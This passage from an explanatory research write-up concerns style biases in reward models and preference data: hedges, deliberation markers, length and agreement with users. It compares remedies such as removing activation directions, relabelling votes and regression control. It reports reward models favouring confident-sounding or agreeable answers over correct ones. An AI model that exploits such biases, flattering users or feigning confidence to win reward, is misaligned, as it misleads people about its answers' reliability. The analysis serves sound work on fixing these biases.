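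All four figures would be 100% if the models followed the strict version of the target order. The repair moved the first two closer to 100% but the last two further away, because the original models had favoured plain answers almost regardless of whether those answers were right. The repaired models were closer to ignoring hedges than to meeting the full target. Still, their remaining preference for plain answers depended partly on knowledge, as it was now stronger when they could identify the right answer.

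After the repair, the average loss of accuracy from hedging a correct answer almost disappeared across all the datasets. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, stayed at about 70%. When the repair changed a model's choice on that test, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain than the previous choice (3.29 against 2.40 out of 10), so the direction also affects how the models score hedging in more natural text.

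Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers ended answers with "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it could pick the right answer. Removing the confidence directions completely raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half left the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B unchanged.

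The method did not work well for the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues didn't test reconsideration cues. A "wait" that only adds a phrase might be as easy to remove as a hedge, but one that introduces a real correction may be harder to separate from the quality of the answer.

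### Dropping or relabelling suspect choices

Developers can also change the preference data by removing or reversing choices that style seems to have influenced, but this can easily create a new bias.

Suppose graders compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one correct and one wrong answer. In half the pairs only the correct answer has deliberation markers, and in the other half only the wrong answer does. Graders choose the correct answer 70% of the time when it has the markers and 60% of the time when it doesn't.

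| What the developer does | Choices left | Wins for the answer with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 550 (55%) |
| Drops wins by wrong answers with markers | 800 | 350 (44%) |
| Reverses wins by wrong answers with markers | 1,000 | 350 (35%) |
| Drops all wins by wrong answers | 650 | 350 (54%) |
| Reverses all wins by wrong answers | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

Targeting only the suspicious mistakes turns a bias towards markers into a bias against them. Dropping every mistake leaves most of the original imbalance. Of the three approaches, only reversing every mistake removes the imbalance, and this requires knowing the correct answer to every question.

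Something similar seems to have happened with length. The developers of four of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had selected training data to remove a preference for long responses. One of these models, from the research institute AllenAI, preferred a short correct answer to a wrong one 81.2% of the time, but a long correct answer only 56.2% of the time. Removing a length direction raised the figure for long correct answers to 75.5%. Fein and colleagues warn that correcting one feature can shift a bias to another, because such features tend to occur together.

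Arena removes votes for reasons that don't depend on how a response sounds. It limits repeated prompts, excludes conversations in which users try to find out a model's name, and filters out people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These rules are less likely to favour or penalise a particular marker, but they also won't remove votes from careful people who were persuaded by a confident tone.

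### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | List of markers | Known correct answers | Access to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression control | Needed | Helpful for separating style from quality | Not needed |
| Tied content-matched pairs | Needed | Not needed | Must train or retrain it |
| Wrong answers in an attractive style | Needed | Needed, or a reliable judgement of which response is better | Must train or retrain it |
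| Removing a direction | Needed to write the example pairs | Needed only for testing | Needs its internal activity |
| Reversing all mistaken choices | Not needed | Needed | Must train or retrain it |

Regression control requires only the votes and the responses, so it is practical for a public leaderboard. It adjusts the ranking but leaves the preference data unchanged, so a reward model trained on the same votes can still learn the bias. Removing a direction suits developers who already have a reward model and don't want to train another.

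Reversing mistaken choices is the only remedy here that doesn't require developers to guess in advance which phrases sway people. But it requires knowing the correct answers, and developers who know them can reward correctness directly and may not need human choices for those questions. For advice and other questions without an answer key, developers have to rely on a list of markers and their own judgement about how much each should count.
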